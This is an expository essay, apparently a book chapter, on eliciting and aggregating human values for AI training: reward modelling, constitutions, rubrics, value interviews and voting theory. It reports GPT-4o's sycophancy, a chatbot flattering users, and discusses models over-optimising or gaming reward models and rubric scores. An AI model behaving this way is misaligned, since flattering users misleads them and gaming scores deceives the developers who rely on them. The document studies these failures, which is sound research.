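The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had until then kept sycophancy down. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had at first said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

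Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

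OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the problem that signal caused. The user trial's failure is easier to explain, because the trial and the new reward both depended on whether users liked an answer. The trial was therefore unlikely to catch a mistake that users enjoyed. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than independent raters would, because users who hold a false belief will tend to approve of answers that agree with it.

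### Values and the features that accompany them

A model can learn the wrong preference even from careful raters if good answers share some irrelevant feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, these doctors all practise family medicine. An assistant that learned from these choices might recommend any doctor who explains things well, or any family doctor.

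The benchmark deliberately pairs values with writing styles, then swaps the pairings to test which of the two a language model uses to predict a user's choices. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 descriptions of the user's choices between two AI tools. In one version, the user always prefers a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding tool that writes informally or a fair tool that writes formally. A model that relies on the value would predict the harm-avoiding tool, while one that relies on style would predict the fair tool.

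Ashkinaze and colleagues took eleven values, including justice, benevolence and tradition, from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For the surface features, they had GPT-4o suggest pairs such as formal and informal address, then used people's ratings to select 20 pairs that seemed shallow, widely applicable and evenly balanced in appeal. They sampled 400 combinations of values, features and settings (including healthcare, finance and law), which gave 12,000 test questions per model.

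Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones, and increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Results also varied by value, with the models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%.

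It's less clear that 30% is a bad score, because the examples support both explanations equally and a model that predicts formality hasn't misread them. Some people do care about style, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. In the human checks, people predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but this doesn't settle the matter because they had been told which value the user preferred and didn't have to choose between the value and the style. The low score after explicit instructions is stronger evidence of a weakness. The models could identify which option reflected which value when told what the values were, so the difficulty seems to be in inferring the value from the choices.

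All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems. The benchmark also tests how finished models interpret examples in a prompt, not how reward models learn from them, but the ambiguity affects reward models too. If every answer that raters prefer is both accurate and formal, a reward model trained on those preferences may reward confident, formal errors.

### Ways to limit the damage

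One remedy is to stop training before quality starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the permitted drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but developers still have to find the point of peak quality in practice, and the reward model's own score won't show where it is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. These evaluations can still miss a problem that nobody designed them to measure, as the GPT-4o episode shows.

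Developers can also make the reward reflect uncertainty by training several reward models and lowering an answer's reward when their scores disagree, for instance by using the lowest score. If three models score an answer at 2, 2 and −1, it counts as −1, so training is less likely to reinforce it. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, though one of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that combining reward models doesn't eliminate it. This works best for errors that differ from one reward model to another. If every model learned from raters who prefer answers that agree with them, the models may all give a sycophantic answer the same high score.

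New comparisons address the problem of unfamiliar answers more directly. After a round of training, the developer collects judgments of the new model's outputs, refits the reward model and trains again. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Starting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation. As in the earlier experiments, the judgments came from a reward model, so the study doesn't show whether new human ratings would correct a bias that persists among the raters.

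When developers know about a particular bias, they can subtract its effect from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the chatbot example it is 1 point, which cancels the reward model's error and leaves the chance of agreeing at 20%. They didn't test this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Such a penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. But the study of DPO-type methods found that a correction for length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may even have increased it.

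Better conditions for raters would address the cause. Developers could give raters more time, tools for checking facts, or questions in their own field, and could have someone other than the user judge the answers. The evidence that these changes would help is thin. Shapira and colleagues' claim about independent raters is a conjecture, and the report that some GPT-4o testers noticed something wrong is encouraging but anecdotal. Those testers had spent a long time with the model, whereas a user can give a thumbs-up in a second.

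Automatic checks do not need human raters, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can. But a program can check only what someone can specify. It could confirm that a kidney allocation follows the hospital's rules, but not that the rules give the right weight to waiting time.

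## Writing values down in words

A language model can read an instruction and compare an answer with it, so it can attempt checks that an ordinary program can't, such as whether the answer corrects a patient's mistake without causing panic. This lets developers state what they want in ordinary sentences and have a model turn those sentences into training data or scores.

### Training on principles

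In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and used it to train a model in two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, criticises its answer in light of one principle, and rewrites it. The model repeats the criticism and rewriting several times, with a principle drawn at random each time, and the developers then train it on the rewritten answers.

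Suppose the first draft supports the transplant patient's wish to stop taking anti-rejection drugs. If the principle is to look for ways the answer could cause harm, the critique should point out that the patient could lose the kidney. The revision should then tell the patient to keep taking the drugs and call the transplant team.

The second stage replaces the human rater. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model judges which one better fits a randomly drawn principle. The judge's probabilities become the labels for a reward model. Suppose the judge gives the correcting answer an 80% chance of being the better one, and d is that answer's lead in the reward model's scores. The loss for the pair is

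−0.8 × log σ(d) − 0.2 × log σ(−d),

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, so that d = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The rest of the training is ordinary RLHF. Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used the principles only for harmlessness. People who compared the results judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm, and the new models were also less evasive.

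In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that such principles are vague and that nothing determines which one takes priority in a given case. The original method picks a principle at random. This gives every principle the same weight, so a developer who splits a principle about harm into two makes harm come up nearly twice as often. People who weight attributes also give an objective too much weight when an analyst splits it, but here the procedure does so automatically.

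### The documents now in use

Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, from May 2023, was a set of instructions for avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers. Claude struggled to apply these instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The version announced in Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them at length, but still contains a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank answers. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the document as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and names Claude as its primary audience.

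OpenAI writes its equivalent, the Model Spec, mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each instruction has a level of authority. Hard safety rules override anything a developer or user asks for, while most other rules are defaults that developers and users can change. For grey areas, the Spec lists considerations to balance and gives pairs of short answers, one that follows the Spec and one that violates it. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The answer that follows the Spec provides the plan, and the other starts by raising ethical questions about the business.

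In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that these values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

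In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI discusses the gap between what people ask for and what they would want after reflection. It warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

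### Scoring answers with a rubric

A rubric applies written values more mechanically. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. This is the same arithmetic as the surgeon's point system, with written criteria in place of life-years and waiting time.

The weights and criteria can come from the public. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. The researchers used language models to remove unusable material, which left 986 prompts and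 about 15,000 criteria.

In the full version of the dataset, each criterion that an answer meets contributes its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The answer's score is the total divided by the highest achievable total. The table applies this rule to invented criteria for the transplant patient's question.

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
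|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that stopping the drugs can cause rejection | 8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| Suggests questions for the transplant team | 10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Scolds the patient | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

The maximum score is 26. An answer that only warns the patient scores 16 out of 26 (0.62), and one that also scolds the patient scores 6 (0.23).

The second criterion has only one rater because participants never saw the criteria others wrote. One person who gives their own suggestion a 10 therefore counts as much as 16 people whose ratings average 5. Because ratings are averaged, a criterion that eight people rate 9 and eight rate −9 contributes nothing, just like one that nobody cares about.

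### What pruning loses

Hitzig and colleagues also made a core version with at most four criteria per prompt. Language models, with some human review, rewrote every criterion so that meeting it was good, merged overlapping criteria, and picked those with the highest average ratings that were compatible with one another. About 95% of prompts had four criteria. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

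The core version discards the strength of people's ratings and favours the dominant views among the participants, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. It also removes open disagreements. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither criterion made the core list, but a request for simple analogies did.

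Pruning hardly affected the predictions, however. In a follow-up study, 685 earlier participants and 297 new recruits from 31 countries ranked answers to 140 of the prompts. They compared the original favourite with two rewrites of it, one meant to meet more of the criteria and one meant only to be clearer and more helpful. For both versions of the rubric and both groups of people, the higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ordering on 75% of pairs with the full rubric and 76% with the core one. These last two figures are higher partly because combining many rankings cancels out individual differences.

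The scores matched the crowd's preferences on only 61% of pairs of answers from the first study with the full rubric and 58% with the core one, even though the same people had written the criteria after seeing those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers aren't comparable, but they also found that preferences are easier to predict when the gaps between scores are wider. The first set had a wider spread of scores, so its preferences should have been easier to predict. Agreement may have been higher in the follow-up because it used rewrites of a good answer. If people like thorough answers, and thorough answers also meet more criteria, the score can predict which answer they prefer without capturing the values in dispute. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how well the rubric ranks answers that take different positions.

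Hitzig and colleagues used the rubrics to compare five models from the GPT-5 family, which typically met about two of the four core criteria. The reasoning versions scored higher than the chat versions, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. Hitzig and colleagues present the score as a diagnostic and warn that a model trained to maximise it could learn to write long answers that touch on every criterion superficially. The medical experiment described earlier, in which training raised a rubric score while true quality fell, supports this warning.

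### Extracting principles from choices

Developers can also start with people's choices between answers and infer principles from them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had a language model propose principles that might explain why a person had chosen one answer over another. They grouped similar proposals and kept one from each group. The model then judged, for each comparison, whether each principle favoured the chosen answer, the rejected answer or neither. The principles that best matched people's choices became the constitution. The researchers tested the constitution by giving it to a language model and checking how many of the original choices the model could reproduce.

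An extracted constitution is much easier to inspect than a reward model. If one of its principles is "choose the longer answer", the developer has found a bias that would otherwise stay hidden among millions of network weights. But the constitution is paramorphic in Hoffman's sense, because it doesn't show why people chose as they did. If the preferred answers are always both accurate and formal, neither the extraction procedure nor a reward model can determine which quality the raters were choosing for. People may be more tempted to mistake a constitution for the raters' own reasons because it is written in readable sentences.

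### Letting a model ask the questions

A language model can also interview people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 asked people open questions, asked them yes-or-no questions or invented borderline cases for them to judge. The topics were which articles a person would like to read, what counts as a valid email address, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. After a few minutes of questions, a model used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases. These predictions were often better than those based on instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. People also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of, so interviews may help bring out objectives people omit from their own lists.

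Klingefjord and colleagues designed an interview specifically about values. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria behind people's choices, excluding criteria that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

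Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a question that someone might ask a chatbot. The 500 participants, who were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, chose one of three:

- a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion
- a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework
- a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used

GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which had a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, and the participant could edit the card. A card on abortion, for example, might list ways to help the girl make her own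 decision as something to look for. Of the participants, 97% produced a card.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value either clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against other concerns. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

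Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values. Suppose people judge value A wiser than each of three other values, and value D wiser than A. With PageRank's usual damping factor of 0.85 and a score of 1 for each of the three lowest values, A scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02. D ranks above A even though it has only one arrow and A has three. A value that few people have considered can therefore rank first, but a single mistaken arrow can also decide the result.

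The researchers saw the intended effect in the abortion case. Among 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". Its PageRank position rose as more people took part, whereas it would have fallen slightly if ranked by direct votes.

### How much the interview contributes

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and that 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, even though they could see another value that people had voted wiser. People who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as the rest. The study comes closer to testing endorsement than most studies of elicitation do.

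The study by Klingefjord and colleagues does not show how much of each card came from the participant. GPT-4 conducted the interview, drafted the card and wrote the stories that participants judged, and it was instructed to make each change in the stories look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could check for this by writing an equally persuasive story for the reverse change and seeing which convinces more people. To check the cards, they could borrow the older recognition test and ask participants, some weeks later, to find their own card among other people's cards on the same question.

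Some of the agreement also follows from the definition of a value. A participant who says abortion is murder has made a moral claim that others deny, but the interview moves on to what the person attends to when choosing. The resulting card may describe a value the person sincerely holds and still leave out the belief they most wanted to express. The researchers regard most such conflicts as illusory and left out the ones they couldn't resolve, which arose about 4% of the time.

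The evidence that the values apply beyond the original questions is also ambiguous. When participants saw values from all three scenarios, they picked those from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and those from the other two 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. It could equally mean that people approve of almost any well-phrased value, which would undermine the claim that different situations call for different values. The values shown were also chosen for their similarity to the participant's own, so the two rates were likely to be close.

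The paper left training a model on the graph for later work. A commenter on the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* argued that the example conversations worked because a language model applied the values mildly, with the common sense it had learned from human text. A system trained hard to produce text that people rate highly on the same values would have an incentive to manipulate the raters, so a better description of values doesn't by itself prevent over-optimisation.

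### Words need a reader

Even a specific criterion leaves room for interpretation. In one CoVal example, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. In the researchers' scoring, an answer from GPT-5's chat version met this criterion, but the answer doesn't affirm this and leaves a blank for the family's own belief. Another core criterion for the same prompt, to avoid expressing personal opinions, arguably conflicts with the first, although the pruning was supposed to keep only compatible criteria.

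People's criteria may also fail to match their choices, as with the doctors who overrated some attributes. The CoVal figures can't show how common this is, because a score built from many people's ratings will mispredict someone who disagrees with the others, even if that person's own criteria explain their choices well. Comparing each participant's ratings with their own rankings would distinguish this mismatch from disagreement between people.

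People also often don't know their criteria until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners using a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's outputs and checks those criteria against the user's grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed the criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they met a new kind of mistake and reinterpreting old ones to fit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before looking at outputs.

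Some drift in people's criteria is learning, because someone who sees a new kind of mistake can then describe it. But people may also lower their standards to match what the model can do, and the revised criteria look the same either way. CoVal's participants ranked four answers before they rated any criteria, which gave them something concrete to react to but also tied their criteria to the faults of those four answers.

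### What a written value makes possible

The main advantage of written values is that people can argue about them. Hitzig and colleagues give the example of a criterion that tells parents to express unconditional love. Anyone who considers it inappropriate can remove it and see whether the models still rank in the same order. When Mowshowitz compared the new Model Spec with the previous one, he noticed that OpenAI had removed "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of retiring its style guidance, and objected that these were more than matters of style. He could not have made that complaint by looking at the weights of a reward model. OpenAI also reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they have written the trade-offs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

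OpenAI argues that this need won't disappear as models become more capable, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. The argument is convincing, since the surgeon couldn't have learned from any outcome data how many life-years a year of waiting is worth. But it supports writing down the trade-offs, which a list of values doesn't do. "Minimise harm" and "facilitate human agency" are like importance weights without ranges, since neither determines how much risk a model should let an informed patient take.

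A public document also describes only the behaviour its author intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind revisions, teach the wrong thing by accident, miss rare situations or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. It has published a set of test scenarios to measure how closely the models follow the Spec. Without tests like these, readers can argue for changes to the text but can't tell whether those changes would affect the model's behaviour.

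More precise wording is easier to test and argue about, but harder to agree on. Almost everyone can accept "act with care", partly because each reader can imagine a different balance between care and frankness. The model still has to choose a balance when the transplant patient asks about the drugs.

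## Combining the judgments of many people

People disagree about how frank a chatbot should be with a worried patient and how a hospital should allocate donor kidneys. A developer who fits one model to everyone's answers settles these disagreements by a voting rule, usually without having chosen that rule.

### What pooled comparisons add up to

Suppose 100 people compare three rules for allocating kidneys. Rule X allocates by life-years, rule Z allocates by waiting time, and rule Y is a compromise between them. From best to worst, sixty people rank the rules X, Y, Z, and the other forty rank them Y, Z, X. An analyst shows every pair equally often and fits one Bradley–Terry score per rule to the pooled answers.

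| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 60% | 42% |
| X or Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks Y first, although 60% of people prefer X to each alternative. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each rule's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A rule with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the rules by total wins. The Borda count, a voting method, gives the same order. With three options, it awards 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so for every 100 people Y gets 60 + 80 = 140 points, X gets 120 and Z gets 40.

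Y is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank X last. But Y wins only because the survey includes Z, which nobody ranks first. Without Z, X beats Y by 60 to 40. People can also gain by lying. If 21 of the people who favour X pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y falls to 119 points and X wins.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough evenly sampled pairs ranks the options by Borda count, whatever the hidden context. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every option. Otherwise the two may differ, and no method can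 always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility by reading about the grants, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants gains users 3.2 points on average, but 80% of them prefer an answer that leaves the grants out. If low-income students gained only 2 points, users would lose 0.4 points on average, but the recorded choices would be the same.

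Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement stays visible. They tested this on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But scoring by the low end is itself a voting rule that gives extra power to whoever dislikes an answer most.

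### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
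- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

The Borda count violates the second condition, as dropping Z showed. Majority votes on each pair satisfy all three conditions, but their results can form a cycle. If a third of people rank the rules X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

The theorem shows that every method of combining judgments fails for some possible set of rankings, which may not be the one people actually hold. It does not show that all methods are equally bad. In the example, the kidney rules lie on a line from favouring life-years to favouring waiting time, and everyone likes a rule less the further it is from their favourite. Majority votes can't form a cycle when preferences have this shape, and here they rank X first, Y second and Z third.

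Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings, so it doesn't apply to averaging their utilities. But averaging requires a way to compare utilities between people, which neither lotteries nor paired choices provide. The theorem is also about a single ranking for the whole group, so it doesn't apply to a system that gives different people different answers.

### How much a shared model can lose

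A single shared model uses the fewest resources and treats everyone alike. It is also the only option for some decisions. For example, a hospital can't allocate the same kidney by different rules for different people.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in average utility by "distortion", the highest average utility a model could have achieved divided by the average utility it does achieve. They assume that each person's choices follow that person's own Bradley–Terry model, so the choices carry some information about how strongly people feel. Even then, pooled comparisons can hide large differences in average value. Suppose 19% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Suppose also that people choose an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the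 time. Against any other answer, the minority will then choose A 99% of the time and the majority 39% of the time, for an average of about half. The other answers also beat one another half the time, so the pooled data don't single out A, although its average value is about 2.3 times that of any other answer.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, at this level of consistency and with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34. Nash learning, which looks for the mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes, reaches that limit. RLHF and DPO have a worse guarantee. When training must also keep the model close to its starting point, their distortion can grow without limit for some ways of choosing which pairs of answers people compare. The researchers constructed these worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much RLHF loses in practice.

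Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a more concrete estimate, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison each for some of these people and used the others' ratings to check how satisfied various groups would be. When Nash learning was used to choose one policy for everyone, the worst-served group would have got 28% more utility on average from a mix of coffees chosen for it alone. The gap was only 12% when all four coffees were served equally often. Compared with equal serving, learning from the comparisons raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups.

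### Separate models, or a vote between them

Separate models make sense when different people can be given different answers. If half of users value only answer 1 and the other half only answer 2, any shared policy satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that is given each user's type can satisfy everyone. In the coffee study, a policy that took account of six overlapping groups, defined by features such as age and coffee expertise, reduced the worst group's gap from 28% to 8%. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, so a developer who guessed at the relevant groups might gain less.

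Using a separate model for each group requires knowing who the user is and having enough data on each group. These models can also give users what they want when they shouldn't have it. A model fitted to patients who dislike being corrected might tell the transplant patient that stopping the drugs is fine. Some researchers therefore propose personalisation within limits that apply to everyone, but setting those limits still requires combining people's views.

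When people must share a decision, a developer can fit one model to each person and combine the models' predictions by vote, as the food-donation project described earlier did. This gives people an equal say however many questions they answered, and it requires the developer to choose a voting rule explicitly. In the kidney example, the choice would be between a Borda count, which picks Y, and majority votes, which pick X. However, each person must answer enough questions to fit a model, and errors in the individual models carry over into the vote. Arrow's theorem also still applies to the vote. A milder version of the problem arises even within one model, because a person's priorities may conflict, as Flanigan and Si point out.

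### One word, several wishes

All of these methods assume that people are answering the same question. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) cast doubt on this assumption by analysing what 1,500 people wrote when asked to describe in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. The descriptions came from PRISM, a dataset that covers 75 countries and also records people's ratings of chatbot answers.

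Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus, others wanted to see all sides so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts that are unpopular or "politically incorrect". A model can't always satisfy all of them on a disputed question. People also disagreed directly about whether they wanted other features. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them.

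People also asked for one behaviour by default and another on request, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". They couldn't express such a rule by choosing between two answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't count how many people did this, and they were all invited in the survey question to say how behaviour should vary with context. The percentages are approximate because two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, and because someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

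A system can respect such differences by presenting the range of views and letting the user choose. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related approach for written principles, marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A model could then follow the settled provisions and describe the disagreement about the rest. This suits questions about politics or religion, where the user needs information more than a verdict. It doesn't help when the system must act, and somebody still has to decide which views are serious enough to include. A patient asking about anti-rejection drugs shouldn't get a balanced survey of opinion. The proposal is untested, so nobody knows whether users would find such answers fair or evasive.

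### A constitution chosen by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write the principles for a model. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" on Polis, an online platform for collective discussion, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates and unusable entries.

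The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement supported by 95% of the large group and 40% of the small one has 77% support overall but scores only 0.38. A statement supported by 70% of each group ranks higher, at 0.49. The researchers reworded the top statements as instructions, and these became the public constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

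Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It matched the opinions of every US political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely, probably because it declined to give opinions more often.

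Because only the constitution differed, the change in wording must have caused these effects. The experiment doesn't show that public involvement caused them, since a different list written by experts might have reduced bias just as much. Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how closely the model followed the public's principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose also govern users who disagree with them. The scoring method partly addresses this objection by requiring support for a statement from both opinion groups, but it can't protect a minority too small to form its own group. It also favours statements that nearly everyone accepts, much as pruning did in the CoVal rubrics. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between the chosen principles.

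### Who gets asked, and what they see

Even a perfect voting rule reflects only the people who vote. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States or the United Kingdom and more than 65% were white.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether correcting such a skew changes the resulting model. They drew a panel of 145 people by lottery from PRISM's raters, with quotas to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained small language models on either the panel's preferences or those of all the raters, then judged the models by the principles from the Collective Constitutional AI study. The models trained on the panel ranked higher, despite having far less data. Giving under-represented raters more weight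 also helped, though less. Because the principles came from a representative US sample, a panel built to resemble US adults had an advantage. The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that this panel would suit other populations.

Even well-chosen participants can't express their different values if the answers they compare are all alike. A person who wants a religious answer to a question about grief can't show this by choosing between two secular ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using answers written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, and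 covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" worked better than sampling answers from all 21 models. On average, the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

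PLURAL covers more countries by not asking people to compare answers. Agarwal and colleagues took survey responses from 2,000 people in 20 countries and had language models turn them into about 500,000 invented dilemmas, each with an answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. The respondents never saw these dilemmas, which number about 250 per person. Models trained on one country's data moved closer to that country's profile in a separate study of cultural values, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of strong alternatives. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged these models' answers more representative of national values. But the evaluators were asked which answer was more typical of their country, not which they would want for themselves. A model that passes this test may still badly serve someone who disagrees with most of their compatriots.

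## Whether elicited values are stable

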